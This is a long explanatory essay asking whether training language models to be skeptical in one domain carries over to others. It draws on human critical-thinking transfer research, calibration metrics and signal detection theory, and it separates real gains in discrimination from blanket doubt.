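# Does training a model to be skeptical in one domain transfer to others?

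## What it would mean for skepticism to transfer

Skepticism is the habit of fitting belief to evidence, which means accepting claims that have good support and withholding belief from those that don't. People can learn this habit, and so, to some degree, can large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A student might practice it on psychology experiments, and a model on medical questions. Psychologists call it transfer when the effects of such training also appear on different kinds of material. *How Can Educators Teach Critical Thinking?* (American Educator, 2020) explains that people often don't apply reasoning they were taught in one subject to other subjects. The question is newer for language models, and most of the relevant experiments date from 2025 and 2026.

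Suppose a company trains a model on several thousand medical claims, some well supported and some not, until it reliably objects when the only evidence that a supplement cures migraine is testimonials from eleven customers. Someone then shows the model a weak legal claim from a landlord's website, which says that tenants who break a lease can never recover their deposit and cites one court case from another state. If the model doesn't object, it may have learned only to object when it sees words like "supplement" and "cure".

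Suppose the model does object to the landlord's claim. It may have learned to look at how much evidence supports a claim, as the company wanted, or it may have learned to object to nearly everything. Both explanations predict the same answer here, so a tester also needs to try a well-supported legal claim, which only a model that objects indiscriminately would reject. A genuine counterpart is a true or legitimate item that a tester matches to a false one in this way, and blanket skepticism is the indiscriminate habit it exposes. Blanket skepticism that spreads from medicine to law is also transfer, but an undesirable kind.

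### Three kinds of trained doubt

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it with a shorter round of training aimed at a particular behavior. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply questions with the answers they want, and the training procedure changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make those answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and the procedure makes the kinds of answers that scored well more likely.

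Either method can instill at least three different behaviors that people call doubt. One is stating confidence as a number, such as "80% sure", alongside an answer. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) trained this behavior by example. They put each question to a model many times, measured how often it gave its most common answer, converted that consistency into a realistic confidence figure, and used it as the training target.

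Another behavior is abstention, where the model says it does not know and leaves the question unanswered. Abstention differs from refusal, where a model declines because an answer could do harm. The remaining behavior is source skepticism, which means weighing a source's claims by the source's reliability and the quality of its evidence.

Stated confidence and abstention concern the model's own answer, while source skepticism concerns other people's claims. There is no obvious reason why a model that can tell when its own memory is unreliable should also recognize an unreliable press release. However, all three can err toward too much doubt. A model can report low confidence in everything, decline questions it would have answered correctly, or distrust a sound clinical trial along with customer testimonials.

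### How unlike is the new material?

The question of whether skepticism transfers has no single answer, because new material can differ from the training material in several ways at once. Psychologists argued about transfer for a century without settling much, and Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, attributed this to comparisons between different kinds of transfer. Their taxonomy has nine dimensions. Three describe what a person has learned: the type of skill, the change in performance that a test measures, and the demands on memory. The other six describe the context: the knowledge domain, the physical setting, the time elapsed, the purpose, the social setting, and the modality (such as a lecture or a written test). They considered it misguided to estimate one overall effect size for far transfer, because each study has its own combination of these nine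 dimensions.

The taxonomy describes human learners, and some of it, such as a change of physical setting, does not apply to models. Five kinds of difference carry over reasonably well, though they match the original dimensions only loosely.

| What changes | Nearest dimension in the taxonomy | Example, after training on medical claims |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Knowledge domain | The claim is about contract law |
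| Wording and format | Modality | A multiple-choice question becomes a long email |
| Task | Type of skill, purpose | The model must act on a claim, where before it only rated one |
| Time | Time elapsed | The test follows further training on something else |
| Whether anyone asks for care | Demands on memory | The instructions omit "check the evidence" |

Time works somewhat differently for a model than for a student. A model's weights don't change until somebody trains it again, so the closest equivalent to a student forgetting over the summer is a later round of fine-tuning that overwrites what an earlier one taught.

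Tests of transfer between subjects often change the question format as well. Steyvers and colleagues trained models on three sets of questions, on academic subjects, school arithmetic and trivia, and then tested them on medicine, law and common misconceptions. The form of the answers also differed between the two groups, so a weaker result on law could come from either the subject or the format. They tested transfer between tasks separately, by checking whether a model that had learned to give a numerical confidence in one answer could also say which of two questions it was more likely to get right.

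Skepticism toward sources also depends on the task. In *Beyond Belief* (2026), models sometimes acted on false notices that they explicitly distrusted, and asking them to rate a notice's credibility changed what they did next. A test that only collects ratings can therefore miss cases where a model acts on a notice it distrusts, and it may change the behavior it is meant to measure.

The last row of the table matters because if a test of transfer includes a warning to be careful, part of any good result may be due to the warning. According to *Transfer*, a review written for biology teachers, a student who carries an idea into a new setting must recognize that it is relevant, recall it and then apply it. An instruction to be careful spares the learner the first step. Such an instruction can also help models a good deal, even without training. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent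 Systems* (2026), groups of models debated a question and then voted. When every model had read a false passage beforehand, a one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable raised accuracy reliably in eight of nine combinations of model and task, by as much as 18 percentage points under voting. The warning made no measurable difference when the passage was true or when there was none.

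Near and far transfer are ends of a continuum, and it is also hard to judge from subject labels where a case falls on it. *Transfer* describes two experiments that illustrate this. In one, students who had practiced recalling facts about bat wings successfully applied them to the design of aircraft. In the other, students failed to carry what they had practiced from one concept to another in the same section of a textbook chapter on evolution. The review explains that bats and aircraft both have wings, while the two evolution concepts shared little besides the chapter that would help a student connect them. By the same reasoning, a medical claim that rests on one anecdote may be closer to a legal claim that rests on one anecdote than to a medical claim whose flaw is a badly chosen control group.

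### Confidence that is accurate and confidence that is informative

Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and the share of its answers that are correct. If a model gives 90% confidence for each of 100 answers and 60 are correct, it is poorly calibrated, because its confidence is 30 percentage points higher than its accuracy.

Researchers usually summarize calibration with expected calibration error (ECE). They group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. A perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of 0. If a model's stated confidence is 90% on 50 questions and it gets 30 right, the gap for that group is 0.30. If its stated confidence is 60% on another 50 and it again gets 30 right, the gap is zero, and its ECE across all 100 questions is 0.15.

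Discrimination is the ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones, regardless of the overall level of confidence. A common measure is AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. If a model gives its two correct answers 90% and 60% confidence, and its two wrong answers 70% and 50%, the correct answer has higher confidence in three of the four possible pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, so the AUC is 0.75. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect discrimination.

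A model can do well on ECE and badly on AUC, or the reverse. The model that assigns 90% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time could be trained to assign 60% instead. Its ECE would fall from 0.30 to 0, a perfect score, but its AUC would stay at 0.5, because equal confidence in every answer gives no information about which ones are wrong. If the model then got 85% of a set of legal questions right, it would still assign 60% to each answer, because it had learned only the average difficulty of the first set. Its ECE on the legal questions would be 0.25. In contrast, a model that assigns 95% to its 70 correct answers and 85% to its 30 wrong ones has a perfect AUC but an ECE of 0.29.

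Real training can improve both. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, Steyvers and colleagues reduced the ECE of OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini from 0.75 to 0.04 and raised its AUC from 0.53 to 0.76. The AUC gain is stronger evidence of better judgment, since lowering confidence on every question could have produced much of the drop in ECE. The test questions were new but of the same type as the training questions, so these results show learning but provide little evidence about transfer.

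### Why rejecting more false claims proves little

The same problem appears when a model accepts or rejects claims without giving a number. Suppose a model rejects 60% of false claims before training and 80% after. It may have become better at recognizing falsehood, or it may now reject more claims of every kind, including true ones. In *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, Batailler, Brannon and colleagues make this point about people who judge news stories, and they borrow the remedy from research on perception.

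Signal detection theory assumes that every claim strikes the judge as doubtful to some degree. False claims seem more doubtful on average, but the two groups overlap, like two bell curves side by side. The judge rejects whatever lies beyond a cutoff. Discrimination is the distance between the curves, and the threshold is the position of the cutoff. Two observed shares are enough to estimate both:

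d′ = z(share of false claims rejected) − z(share of true claims rejected)

c = −½ × [z(share of false claims rejected) + z(share of true claims rejected)]

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% about −1. A d′ of zero means that the model rejects true and false claims equally often, and higher is better. A c of zero means that it wrongly rejects true claims as often as it wrongly accepts false ones. The lower the c, the readier the model is to reject. (Batailler and colleagues count acceptances of real news where these formulas count rejections of false claims, which leaves d′ alone and reverses the sign of c.)

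Suppose that before training, a model rejects 60% of false claims and 10% of true ones. Its d′ is z(0.60) − z(0.10), which is about 0.25 + 1.28, or 1.53. Two training methods then each produce a new version of the model.

| | False claims rejected | True claims rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| Model A | 80% | 25% | 1.52 | −0.08 |
| Model B | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |

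The developer's announcement is true of both models, but only model B has become better at telling true claims from false ones. Model A now just needs less doubt to reject a claim. Under the theory's assumptions, d′ can be converted into an AUC, which here is the chance that a random false claim seems more doubtful than a random true one. That chance is 86% before training, and it stays at 86% for model A and rises to 93% for model B.

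Overall accuracy does not reliably show the difference. On a test with equal numbers of true and false claims, model A's accuracy rises slightly, from 75% to 77.5%. On a test of 1,000 claims, 900 of them true, its accuracy falls from 87% to 75.5% because it now rejects 225 true claims instead of 90. A lower threshold can still be the right choice, for instance where one false claim about a drug dose could kill somebody. The choice depends on which errors the developer is willing to tolerate, and a sentence of instructions is often enough to change the threshold.

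In the table, c falls for model B too, although B treats true claims exactly as before. This happens because c measures the cutoff from the midpoint between the two curves, and the midpoint moves when false claims start to seem more doubtful. For this reason, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) caution in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* that a change in measured bias need not mean that the cutoff has moved. They also prefer a method that collects graded ratings and traces performance across many cutoffs, because the simple formulas assume two bell curves of equal width.

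With that method they reanalyzed five studies of *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, browser games that teach players the tricks of online misinformation. Where the true and fake items were comparable, players rated all news as more false after playing and were no better at telling true from fake, much like model A. In *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026) found the opposite across 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Games and videos made people better at telling true from fake without making them more doubtful in general. Neither team treats lower belief in fake news as enough to show that the games work.

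Language models show the same split. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared two small models on a test of when to use a software tool. Their accuracies were nearly equal, at 0.65 and 0.64, but one rarely used the tool even when it should have, and the other used it on most examples, including many where it should not have.

Instructions mostly affect the threshold. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models eight families of standing instructions and measured how they handled safe and unsafe requests. The instructions changed the models' willingness to refuse much more than their ability to tell the requests apart. The experiment covered only refusal on safety grounds, and the three most advanced models were tested on just 28 to 30 requests each. *Represented but misread* (2026)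 reports a similar result for models judging whether a text was AI-written. Telling them that 80% of the texts were AI-written, rather than 20%, moved the threshold (c) by 1.19 on average and the ability to discriminate (d′) by only 0.14, in no consistent direction. A comparison of a model before and after training therefore needs identical instructions both times, or the instructions may account for the shift.

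Training can also move a threshold by itself. Dong and colleagues altered a model's internal activity as it ran to make it readier to approve an action, then trained the original model to imitate the altered copy. The threshold moved with no significant change in discrimination, and the shift carried over to six other benchmarks, including two that did not use yes-or-no answers. Accuracy rose where a model had started out too cautious and fell where it had started out too ready to act. When they trained on correct answers instead, discrimination improved and the threshold also moved. These were decisions about using tools, which is quite different from doubting a medical claim, but they show that a threshold shift can spread well beyond the training material while discrimination stays about the same. For skepticism training, it therefore matters which of the two changes spreads, and how far.

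## Does teaching people critical thinking carry over to new subjects?

For most of the history of European education, teachers believed that hard subjects train the mind in general. Plato wanted the leading men of the state to study arithmetic, medieval scholars favored logic, and the humanists added Latin and Greek. In *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett (1988) trace this belief, known as formal discipline, and describe how psychologists began to attack it in the late nineteenth century.

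The best-known experiments in that attack tested very small skills. In *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (1901), Thorndike and Woodworth had people practice marking every word containing both *e* and *s* on a page, and tested them on marking words before and after the practice. In related experiments, people guessed the areas of rectangles and learned the true area after each guess. Their guesses improved more for rectangles than for other shapes. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice carries over only when both tasks share an identical element, such as a remembered standard of size.

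One participant was an exception and improved about as much on the new shapes. This person had apparently noticed a tendency to err in one direction and corrected for it in every guess. That is real transfer, but the correction doesn't require being better at telling areas apart, so it resembles a shift in threshold more than a gain in discrimination.

According to American Educator, Thorndike also compared high school students' test scores in autumn and spring, and found that those who had taken Latin showed no special gain. He came to see training the mind as developing "thousands of particular independent capacities".

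These findings are strong evidence against the idea that the mind is like a muscle. They are weaker evidence about whether skepticism transfers, because there is no general principle to learn about words that contain *e* and *s*. By contrast, someone who learns why small samples mislead could apply that in almost any subject.

### A lesson with gumballs

Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986), in *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, taught people the law of large numbers, which holds that a larger random sample tends to give a better estimate of the population it came from. The training took about 25 minutes. One group read a four-page explanation and watched an experimenter draw samples of 1, 4 and 25 gumballs from an urn in which 70% were blue. A second group read three worked examples about things that people can measure objectively, and a third got both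 the explanation and the examples. Of the two comparison groups, one got no training and the other read only a one-sentence definition of the law and a brief example.

The 347 participants, adults and high school students from New Jersey, then wrote answers to 18 everyday problems. In one, a man named Keith plays two slot machines for a couple of minutes a day and decides that an old man who has played them for years is wrong about which one pays. In others, they had to say which make of car would need fewer repairs, or which of two colleges a student would like better.

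Without training, people used some statistical idea in 42% of their answers, and the one-sentence definition made no real difference (44%). The figure was 54% after the examples, 56% after the explanation and 64% after both. Among answers that used statistics, the share that used it properly also rose, from 54% without training to 71% with the full training.

The study became famous because people's gains didn't depend on the subject of the problem. People who had seen examples only about measurable things improved just as much on problems about lotteries and personal preferences. In a second experiment, with 166 undergraduates at the University of Michigan, Fong and colleagues varied the subject of the examples and again found no advantage for the subject people had trained on.

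They also checked whether people had simply learned to complain about small samples. On seven problems this complaint would have been wrong, usually because the sample was large. Training made no noticeable difference on four of them. On the other three, about 16% of trained participants made the mistake, versus about 10% of untrained ones. This overuse was small compared with the gain in correct use. The people who overused the rule seem to have understood it least. On one problem with both a large sample and a tiny one, nobody who wrongly objected to the large sample gave a good statistical answer about the tiny one.

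There are two reasons to be careful with this result. First, the test came immediately after the lesson, when the law of large numbers was fresh in participants' minds. Fong and colleagues acknowledge this, and they suspect that transfer would have been less even with narrower subjects, such as sports alone. Second, the test booklet told trained participants that the law might help with many of the problems. The group given only a one-sentence definition got similar encouragement and did no better, so the hint can't explain the gains by itself. But it may still have helped people a great deal if they had just learned how to use the law.

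The same researchers therefore looked at longer training and less obvious tests. They asked why a traveling businesswoman is usually disappointed when she returns to restaurants where she once had an excellent meal. One good answer is that the first meal was partly luck. About 5% of college students with no statistics course gave an answer of this kind, compared with 80% of a group of scientists, nearly all with doctorates, though the two groups differ in many other ways. In a final experiment, they disguised the test as an opinion survey, and the benefits of a statistics course still appeared.

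### What years of study change

Lehman and colleagues, who included one of the same psychologists, followed graduate students in law, medicine, psychology and chemistry at the University of Michigan through their first two years. They tested the students on both scientific and everyday problems. One problem presented the claim that the bald eagle population was growing because an annual bird watch had recorded 35% more sightings. A good reasoner would see that a rise in sightings of other birds would weaken the claim, since more people may have been watching.

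Psychology students improved dramatically on problems about statistics and research methods, and medical students improved substantially, but law and chemistry students did not improve measurably. Psychology, medical and law students all improved on problems about if-then rules, while chemistry students did not. The law students' improvement makes sense because much of law concerns what people may do if some condition holds.

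Practice with the test does not explain the gains, because a separate group of 129 medical students who took it twice within about six weeks did no better the second time. Selection is harder to rule out, since students choose their own field and only 18 of the 31 chemistry students were still enrolled two years later. But a smaller follow-up at UCLA suggests that the content of the training matters. Psychology students there gained less than at Michigan, and the difference came from those in areas such as physiological and experimental psychology. Students of social, developmental and clinical psychology, who constantly have to worry about confounded variables, did improve.

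The old belief in formal discipline may have been partly right, and wrong mainly about which subjects to teach. A rule can also be too abstract to help. Suppose four cards show A, B, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. To check that every vowel has an even number on the back, you need to turn over A and 7, but few people get this right. Lehman and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which even a course in formal logic did not help students with problems of this form. A brief lesson on how obligations work did help, especially when the problem could be understood as a question about whether someone had met an obligation.

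### The recognition problem

People often fail to think of a rule that they know and can use. In the gumball experiment, participants across all groups used statistics in 75% of their answers about obviously random events such as lotteries, but in only 33% of their answers about matters of personal judgment. When they did use statistics, the quality of their reasoning was about the same for both, so the subject mainly affected whether they noticed that statistics were relevant.

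Two psychologists, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak, devised the classic demonstration that people can learn a solution in one subject and fail to apply it in another. A doctor wants to destroy a tumor with rays, but a ray strong enough to do that would also destroy the healthy tissue in its path. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumor. Some participants first read a story about attackers who captured a fortress by splitting up and converging on it from several sides. According to American Educator, people who had just read the story still failed to solve the tumor problem. When the experimenters mentioned that the story might help, nearly everyone solved it.

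Suppose a student learns in a psychology class that a treatment group means little without a comparison group. A month later, the student sees a gym advertise that 80% of its members lost weight. The student could explain what is missing if somebody asked, but may not notice it without being asked. Students taking a critical thinking exam know to look for such flaws, so they can score well and still be easy to fool outside the exam.

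Teachers can help students apply what they learn to new subjects. In one experiment that the same article describes, business students read a story about a shipping problem between international companies and another about two college students planning a trip. The same type of contract solved both problems. Two weeks later, students who had to compare the stories were more likely to use that type of contract on a new problem than students who only read them. A lot of practice also helps, because people who have met the law of large numbers in many settings stop paying attention to whether a problem is about cars or savings bonds. *Easier Said Than Taught* (2026), a review of critical thinking in higher education, similarly calls for practice and for teaching that gets students to use dormant knowledge in unfamiliar settings.

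### Can anyone think critically about an unfamiliar subject?

Daniel Willingham, the psychologist who wrote the American Educator article, thinks recognition is only part of the difficulty. He argues that critical thinking depends so much on subject knowledge that schools should teach it separately in each subject.

He argues that what counts as good evidence differs between disciplines, so "analyze" means one thing in literary criticism and another in mathematics. Some principles do hold everywhere, he says, such as that a conflict of interest weakens an argument, but people who learn them in one setting often fail to apply them in another. He adds that even a person who remembers the right principle at the right moment may not know enough to use it. For example, everybody can learn that a control group should resemble the treatment group, but to match the groups in an experiment on learning,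 one has to know the research on what affects learning.

Willingham adds that experts lose much of their advantage when they leave their specialty, even for a neighboring one. Neurologists, for example, are not good at diagnosing heart conditions. He also points out that evaluations of general thinking programs usually test students on the kind of task they practiced. When researchers did test for transfer, they found either no gains or modest ones that faded quickly.

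Fong and colleagues found that training helped people just as much in subjects it hadn't covered as in those it had. This doesn't refute Willingham, because their problems contained nearly everything a person needed to solve them. For example, anyone can see that a few minutes on a slot machine provides less evidence than several years. The disagreement therefore depends partly on what kind of flaw a skeptic has to find. If a supplement company's only evidence is eleven testimonials, a reader can see the weakness without knowing any medicine. But if the company ran a trial in which the treated patients happened to have a milder form of the disease, a reader can't spot the problem without knowing that the disease has milder forms and that they matter.

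Willingham's own evidence also leaves room for some general ability. He grants that experts outside their field still do better than novices, and that people who stay in school longer score higher on intelligence tests. He is unsure whether good thinkers have many specific skills or a few general ones that nobody has identified yet. His practical claim is only that there is no proven way to teach general skills directly. The strongest challenge to that claim, discussed below, is a more recent experiment with a critical thinking class.

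### What the average course achieves

*Instructional Interventions Affecting Critical Thinking Skills and Dispositions* (Abrami, Bernard and colleagues, 2008) pooled 117 studies with 20,698 participants. On average, trained students scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than students without the training. The effects varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.61. If they followed a bell curve, more than a quarter of them would be below zero. The type of course and the teaching behind it accounted for about a third of the variation. Abrami and colleagues concluded that teachers need to make critical thinking an explicit goal, because students don't reliably pick it up otherwise.

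A larger analysis by Abrami and others (2015) covered 341 effects from better-designed studies and found an average effect of 0.30 on tests of general critical thinking and 0.57 on tests of critical thinking about particular subject content. *Critical thinking as an instructional goal* (2023), a research digest from the Technical University of Munich, explains that an effect of 0.30 means a trained student would do better than an untrained one about 60% of the time, where chance would be 50%. Courses did best when teachers explained abstract principles and then had students apply them to concrete topics. In the gumball experiment, too, explanation and examples together worked better than either alone.

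An average gain of 0.30 is some evidence that critical thinking transfers. General tests typically use material from outside the course, so a student who had only memorized course content shouldn't improve on them. We would also expect a gap like the one between 0.57 and 0.30 if part of the benefit were limited to the subject taught, but the two figures come from different sets of studies and may differ for other reasons.

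Gains on critical thinking tests may not show that the skill carries over to new subjects. Students taking such a test know that they should think critically, so they don't have to recognize when it is needed. Courses can also give them practice with the test's format, such as short arguments with questions about what follows from them. And total scores can rise simply because students have become more inclined to find fault.

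### Doubt about topics the teacher never mentioned

A few researchers have tested transfer more directly, by measuring belief in claims that never came up in class. NC State's *Critical Thinking Instruction in Humanities Reduces Belief in Pseudoscience* (2017) describes one such test, which Anne McLaughlin and Alicia McGill ran in a history course on frauds and mysteries. The 58 students in the course's two sections learned to identify logical fallacies and discussed topics such as Atlantis. The comparison group was 59 students in a psychology course on research methods. At the start and end of the semester, both groups rated their belief in various pseudoscientific claims from 1 to 7.

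Some of the claims were about topics the course covered, while others, such as the claim that the September 11 attacks were an "inside job", were not. In the honors section, average belief fell by one point on the covered topics and by half a point on the others. The regular section showed a similar but smaller change, and the comparison group didn't change.

If the students had learned only facts about topics like Atlantis, their beliefs about September 11 should not have changed. About half the effect carried over, but it is less clear what the students had learned. The reported results don't include any true claims, such as that the CIA secretly drugged people in the 1950s, so the students could have just become more skeptical of everything. They may also have guessed which answers their teacher wanted.

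*Enhancing and Assessing Critical Thinking in a Psychological Research Methods Course* (Stark, 2012) describes a course that taught students to separate scientific claims from pseudoscience, using real examples but none about the paranormal. By the end, students' belief in the paranormal had fallen significantly and they were better at evaluating psychological research, but their scores on a general test of critical thinking had not changed significantly.

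One explanation is that the general test was not sensitive enough to detect the effect of a single course. Another is that the students had learned to recognize a category. Someone who spends a semester hearing about pseudoscience may well conclude that ghosts and telepathy belong to it, without getting any better at judging arguments. The comparison group in the history study loosely fits this second explanation. Those students took a research methods course that covered statistics and study design but did not specifically address critical thinking, and their belief in pseudoscience didn't fall. Perhaps discussing dubious claims as a category reduces such beliefs more than knowledge of methods does, but two courses at different universities are too little evidence to settle this.

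### A class that checked for blanket skepticism

*Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop, Feltz and Conway, 2026) is the most informative study of this question. It compared two critical thinking classes with three other introductory philosophy classes at the same university. In an earlier study, the researchers had found large improvements that lasted 19 weeks, but they could not rule out that the students had merely become more skeptical, so they designed the new study to test this.

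The classes taught five rules. A correlation alone doesn't show that one thing causes another. Extreme results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones (regression to the mean). Money or effort that you can't recover isn't a reason to continue (sunk costs). An option should be judged against the alternatives (opportunity costs). A fair coin doesn't make up for a run of heads (the gambler's fallacy).

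The teaching had two stages, and the second was aimed at the recognition problem. Students first met an easy case for each rule, such as a person who eats a candy bar one day, gets a pimple the next, and concludes that chocolate causes acne. Nearly everyone sees the mistake in such a case. The teacher then invited students to commit openly to the rule and gave them a rhyme to remember it by. For the rest of the semester, students worked on harder cases from many subjects, with problems for different rules mixed together. If a student saw the flaw in the chocolate case but missed it in an argument about capital punishment, the teacher would point back to the easy case and ask whether the mistake was the same.

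Before and after the semester, 397 students rated how much reason a set of facts gave them to accept a conclusion, from 1 (no reason) to 7 (very strong reason). In the causal problem, Moldova passes an anti-crime law, crime falls by 3% over two years, and the conclusion is that the law worked. Bishop and colleagues also wrote sound versions of this problem and the opportunity cost problem. The sound version of the causal problem adds that crime fell by only 1% in similar countries without such a law. A student who has learned to ask for a comparison should doubt the conclusion in the first version and accept it in the sound one.

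| Problem | Trained students, before and after | Other students, before and after | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation as cause | 4.34 → 2.73 | 4.54 → 4.65 | 0.91 |
| Regression to the mean | 4.52 → 2.04 | 4.74 → 4.96 | 1.42 |
| Sunk cost | 5.37 → 1.41 | 5.53 → 5.55 | 2.01 |
| Opportunity cost | 5.38 → 2.24 | 5.38 → 5.65 | 1.35 |
| Gambler's fallacy | 2.19 → 2.15 | 2.30 → 2.66 | 0.18 |
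| Sound causal argument | 4.21 → 3.97 | 4.15 → 4.24 | 0.15 |
| Sound opportunity cost argument | 6.10 → 5.88 | 6.17 → 6.12 | 0.08 |

These are very large effects for a course. Bishop and colleagues estimate that successful attempts to reduce such biases usually have an effect of about 0.5, and researchers seldom measure it more than a few weeks later. Their examples of short-term success include a 1991 study by Fong and Nisbett on the law of large numbers. Students in the course improved on every problem except the gambler's fallacy, probably because they already answered that one well at the start.

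The study is valuable here because students rated sound arguments as well as flawed ones. Before the course, the trained group rated the flawed Moldova argument slightly higher than the sound one. Afterward they rated the sound one 1.24 points higher. On opportunity costs, their gap between the sound and the flawed argument grew from 0.72 to 3.64. The other students' gaps hardly changed on the first pair and shrank a little on the second. Blanket skepticism would have lowered both ratings and left the gaps about the same, so most of the change must come from students getting better at telling sound arguments from flawed ones.

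The training may also have made students more doubtful of sound arguments. The trained group's ratings of these arguments fell by 0.24 and 0.22 points, but these changes were not statistically different from those of the other students. The researchers had decided that a sound argument deserved at least a 4, and the trained group's rating ended just below that on Moldova.

Sixteen months later, 94 of the students, including 28 from the trained group, answered new problems on the same rules. The effects were still between 0.83 and 1.06 on the four rules on which the trained students had improved. One new problem tests whether they had learned only to doubt that laws work. A state introduces rules against water pollution, pollution is unchanged a year later, and the conclusion is that the rules had no effect. Someone who had learned only to doubt laws would agree. The trained students rated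 this conclusion 3.39 on average and the others 4.98, so the trained students had learned something more general.

The trained students' extra doubt was more visible at 16 months. Among students who completed all three tests, ratings of the sound opportunity cost argument had changed differently in the two groups, and now averaged 5.57 for trained students and 6.27 for the others. On the new causal problems, trained students rated the sound argument at 3.68, only slightly above the flawed one. One argument was about cooking oils and the other about lakes, so the small gap could reflect the problems as much as the students. Bishop and colleagues leave open whether the added doubt was excessive or a healthy correction for overconfidence, which would be hard to tell with 28 trained students.

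The study has other limits. Students chose their own classes, though this seems unlikely to explain the results because both groups scored about the same at the start. There were only two trained classrooms. Each test had only one problem per rule, and every test used the same format of facts followed by a conclusion. One of the researchers taught the trained classes, so the test may have reminded students of the course. Two of the four successful rules, on sunk costs and regression to the mean, had no matching problem with a sound conclusion.

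The right answer to the flawed opportunity cost problem is debatable. The reason given for not signing a contract is that it would lose $50,000. The researchers considered this a weak reason at best, since every alternative might be worse. But in ordinary life you can usually just decline, so a reader who rates the reason as strong isn't obviously making a mistake. Some of the improvement on this problem may come from students having learned the course's convention.

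Even with these reservations, the study is a serious challenge to Willingham. It shows that students can learn to recognize a familiar flaw in new subjects and keep that ability for more than a year. It doesn't show that they would recognize the flaw without being given a list of facts and a conclusion, which Willingham would probably consider the harder part.

### What to expect of language models

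If models behave like these students, skepticism training should carry over best when new claims have the same flaw as the training examples and the flaw is easy to see. It should carry over less well when spotting the flaw takes specialist knowledge. Teaching a principle together with examples from several subjects should work better than teaching either alone. Models should also become somewhat more doubtful of sound claims, even if they get better at telling them from flawed ones. As with the fortress story, a test that includes a reminder will probably make transfer look better than it is.

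The comparison with students is weakest on prior knowledge. Willingham worries about students who have never studied the subject, but a large language model has already processed an enormous amount of text on medicine, law and statistics, including many explanations of why small samples mislead. Fine-tuning may therefore act more like the hint in the tumor experiment, getting the model to use a principle it already has rather than teaching it a new one. Broad transfer would then be easier to get than it is with students. A plain instruction might also achieve much of the same effect, so a fair test should compare the fine-tuned model with the same model given only a reminder.

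Motivation also differs between students and models. Bishop and colleagues suspect that their students kept using the rules partly because they had committed to them in front of others and felt some embarrassment when they slipped. The students also had grades to think about. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights whether or not anything like commitment is involved, and it isn't clear what would take the place of motivation in getting a model to keep applying a principle to unfamiliar material.

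A model can get far more practice than the people in these studies, which could make its skepticism either more or less likely to transfer. Fong and colleagues taught their participants for 25 minutes, and Bishop's students had one semester, whereas a developer can easily give a model ten thousand examples. But Bishop's students practiced on deliberately varied cases, and a model trained on ten thousand claims about supplements may learn little beyond how such claims are worded.

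## Teaching a model to state its confidence by example

The closest human counterpart to training a model to state its confidence is a set of psychology experiments that trained people to judge their own answers. Critical thinking courses, by contrast, teach students to judge other people's claims. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people 11 sessions of 200 general knowledge questions each. For each question, people chose between two answers and gave the probability that they were right. After each session, they saw a graph of their calibration and discussed it with an experimenter for five to ten minutes.

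People's calibration improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement came right after the first round of feedback. The training carried over modestly to several related probability tasks and not at all to two others. A second experiment with only three sessions had the same pattern. About a third of the participants seemed to use probabilities well on some tasks before any training.

Such fast learning suggests that people learned something simple. Someone who sees that their "90% sure" answers are right 70% of the time can start giving lower numbers at once, but nobody can learn in one session which of their memories of history and geography to trust. Giving lower numbers would improve calibration without changing discrimination, and *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000) reports that result.

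Stone and Opel designed an experiment to separate the two skills. They showed slides of artworks to 84 students who knew little about art history and asked for the probability that each work came from the later of two periods. Between two rounds of 100 slides, one group saw a graph of their own calibration and got a few minutes of advice, such as avoiding extreme numbers. Another group heard a half-hour lecture on the art of each period. A third group did an unrelated task.

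On the difficult slides, the graph reduced students' overconfidence from 19 percentage points to 11 but made them no better at telling the periods apart. The lecture raised the share of correct answers from 57% to 71% and improved discrimination, but overconfidence stayed at about 18 points. On the easy slides, the lecture increased overconfidence from 4 points to 11, while the graph moved students from 4 points of overconfidence to 2 points of underconfidence.

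Stone and Opel measured whether students could tell one period from another, which isn't quite the same as telling their own right answers from wrong ones. Feedback on their own record mainly changed how confident the students were overall, and they had to learn about art to sort likely from unlikely. Still, the experiment suggests that a model trained to state its confidence might learn a new overall level of confidence, or it might learn to tell its good answers from its bad ones, and the two may not carry over to new subjects equally well.

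### How to turn agreement into a confidence figure

This kind of training dates from 2022, when Kadavath and others reported that language models have internal signals of whether they can answer a question correctly, and Lin and others trained a model to express its uncertainty in words. Lin's team gave all questions of the same type the same target confidence. A model can match such targets by learning which types of question are hard, without identifying which particular answers are wrong.

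Steyvers and colleagues instead gave each question its own target, based on how consistently the model answered it. They asked the model each question ten times, and if the most common answer came up six times, the agreement score was 0.6. For trivia questions, where a model can word the same answer in several ways, a second model first grouped the answers that meant the same thing.

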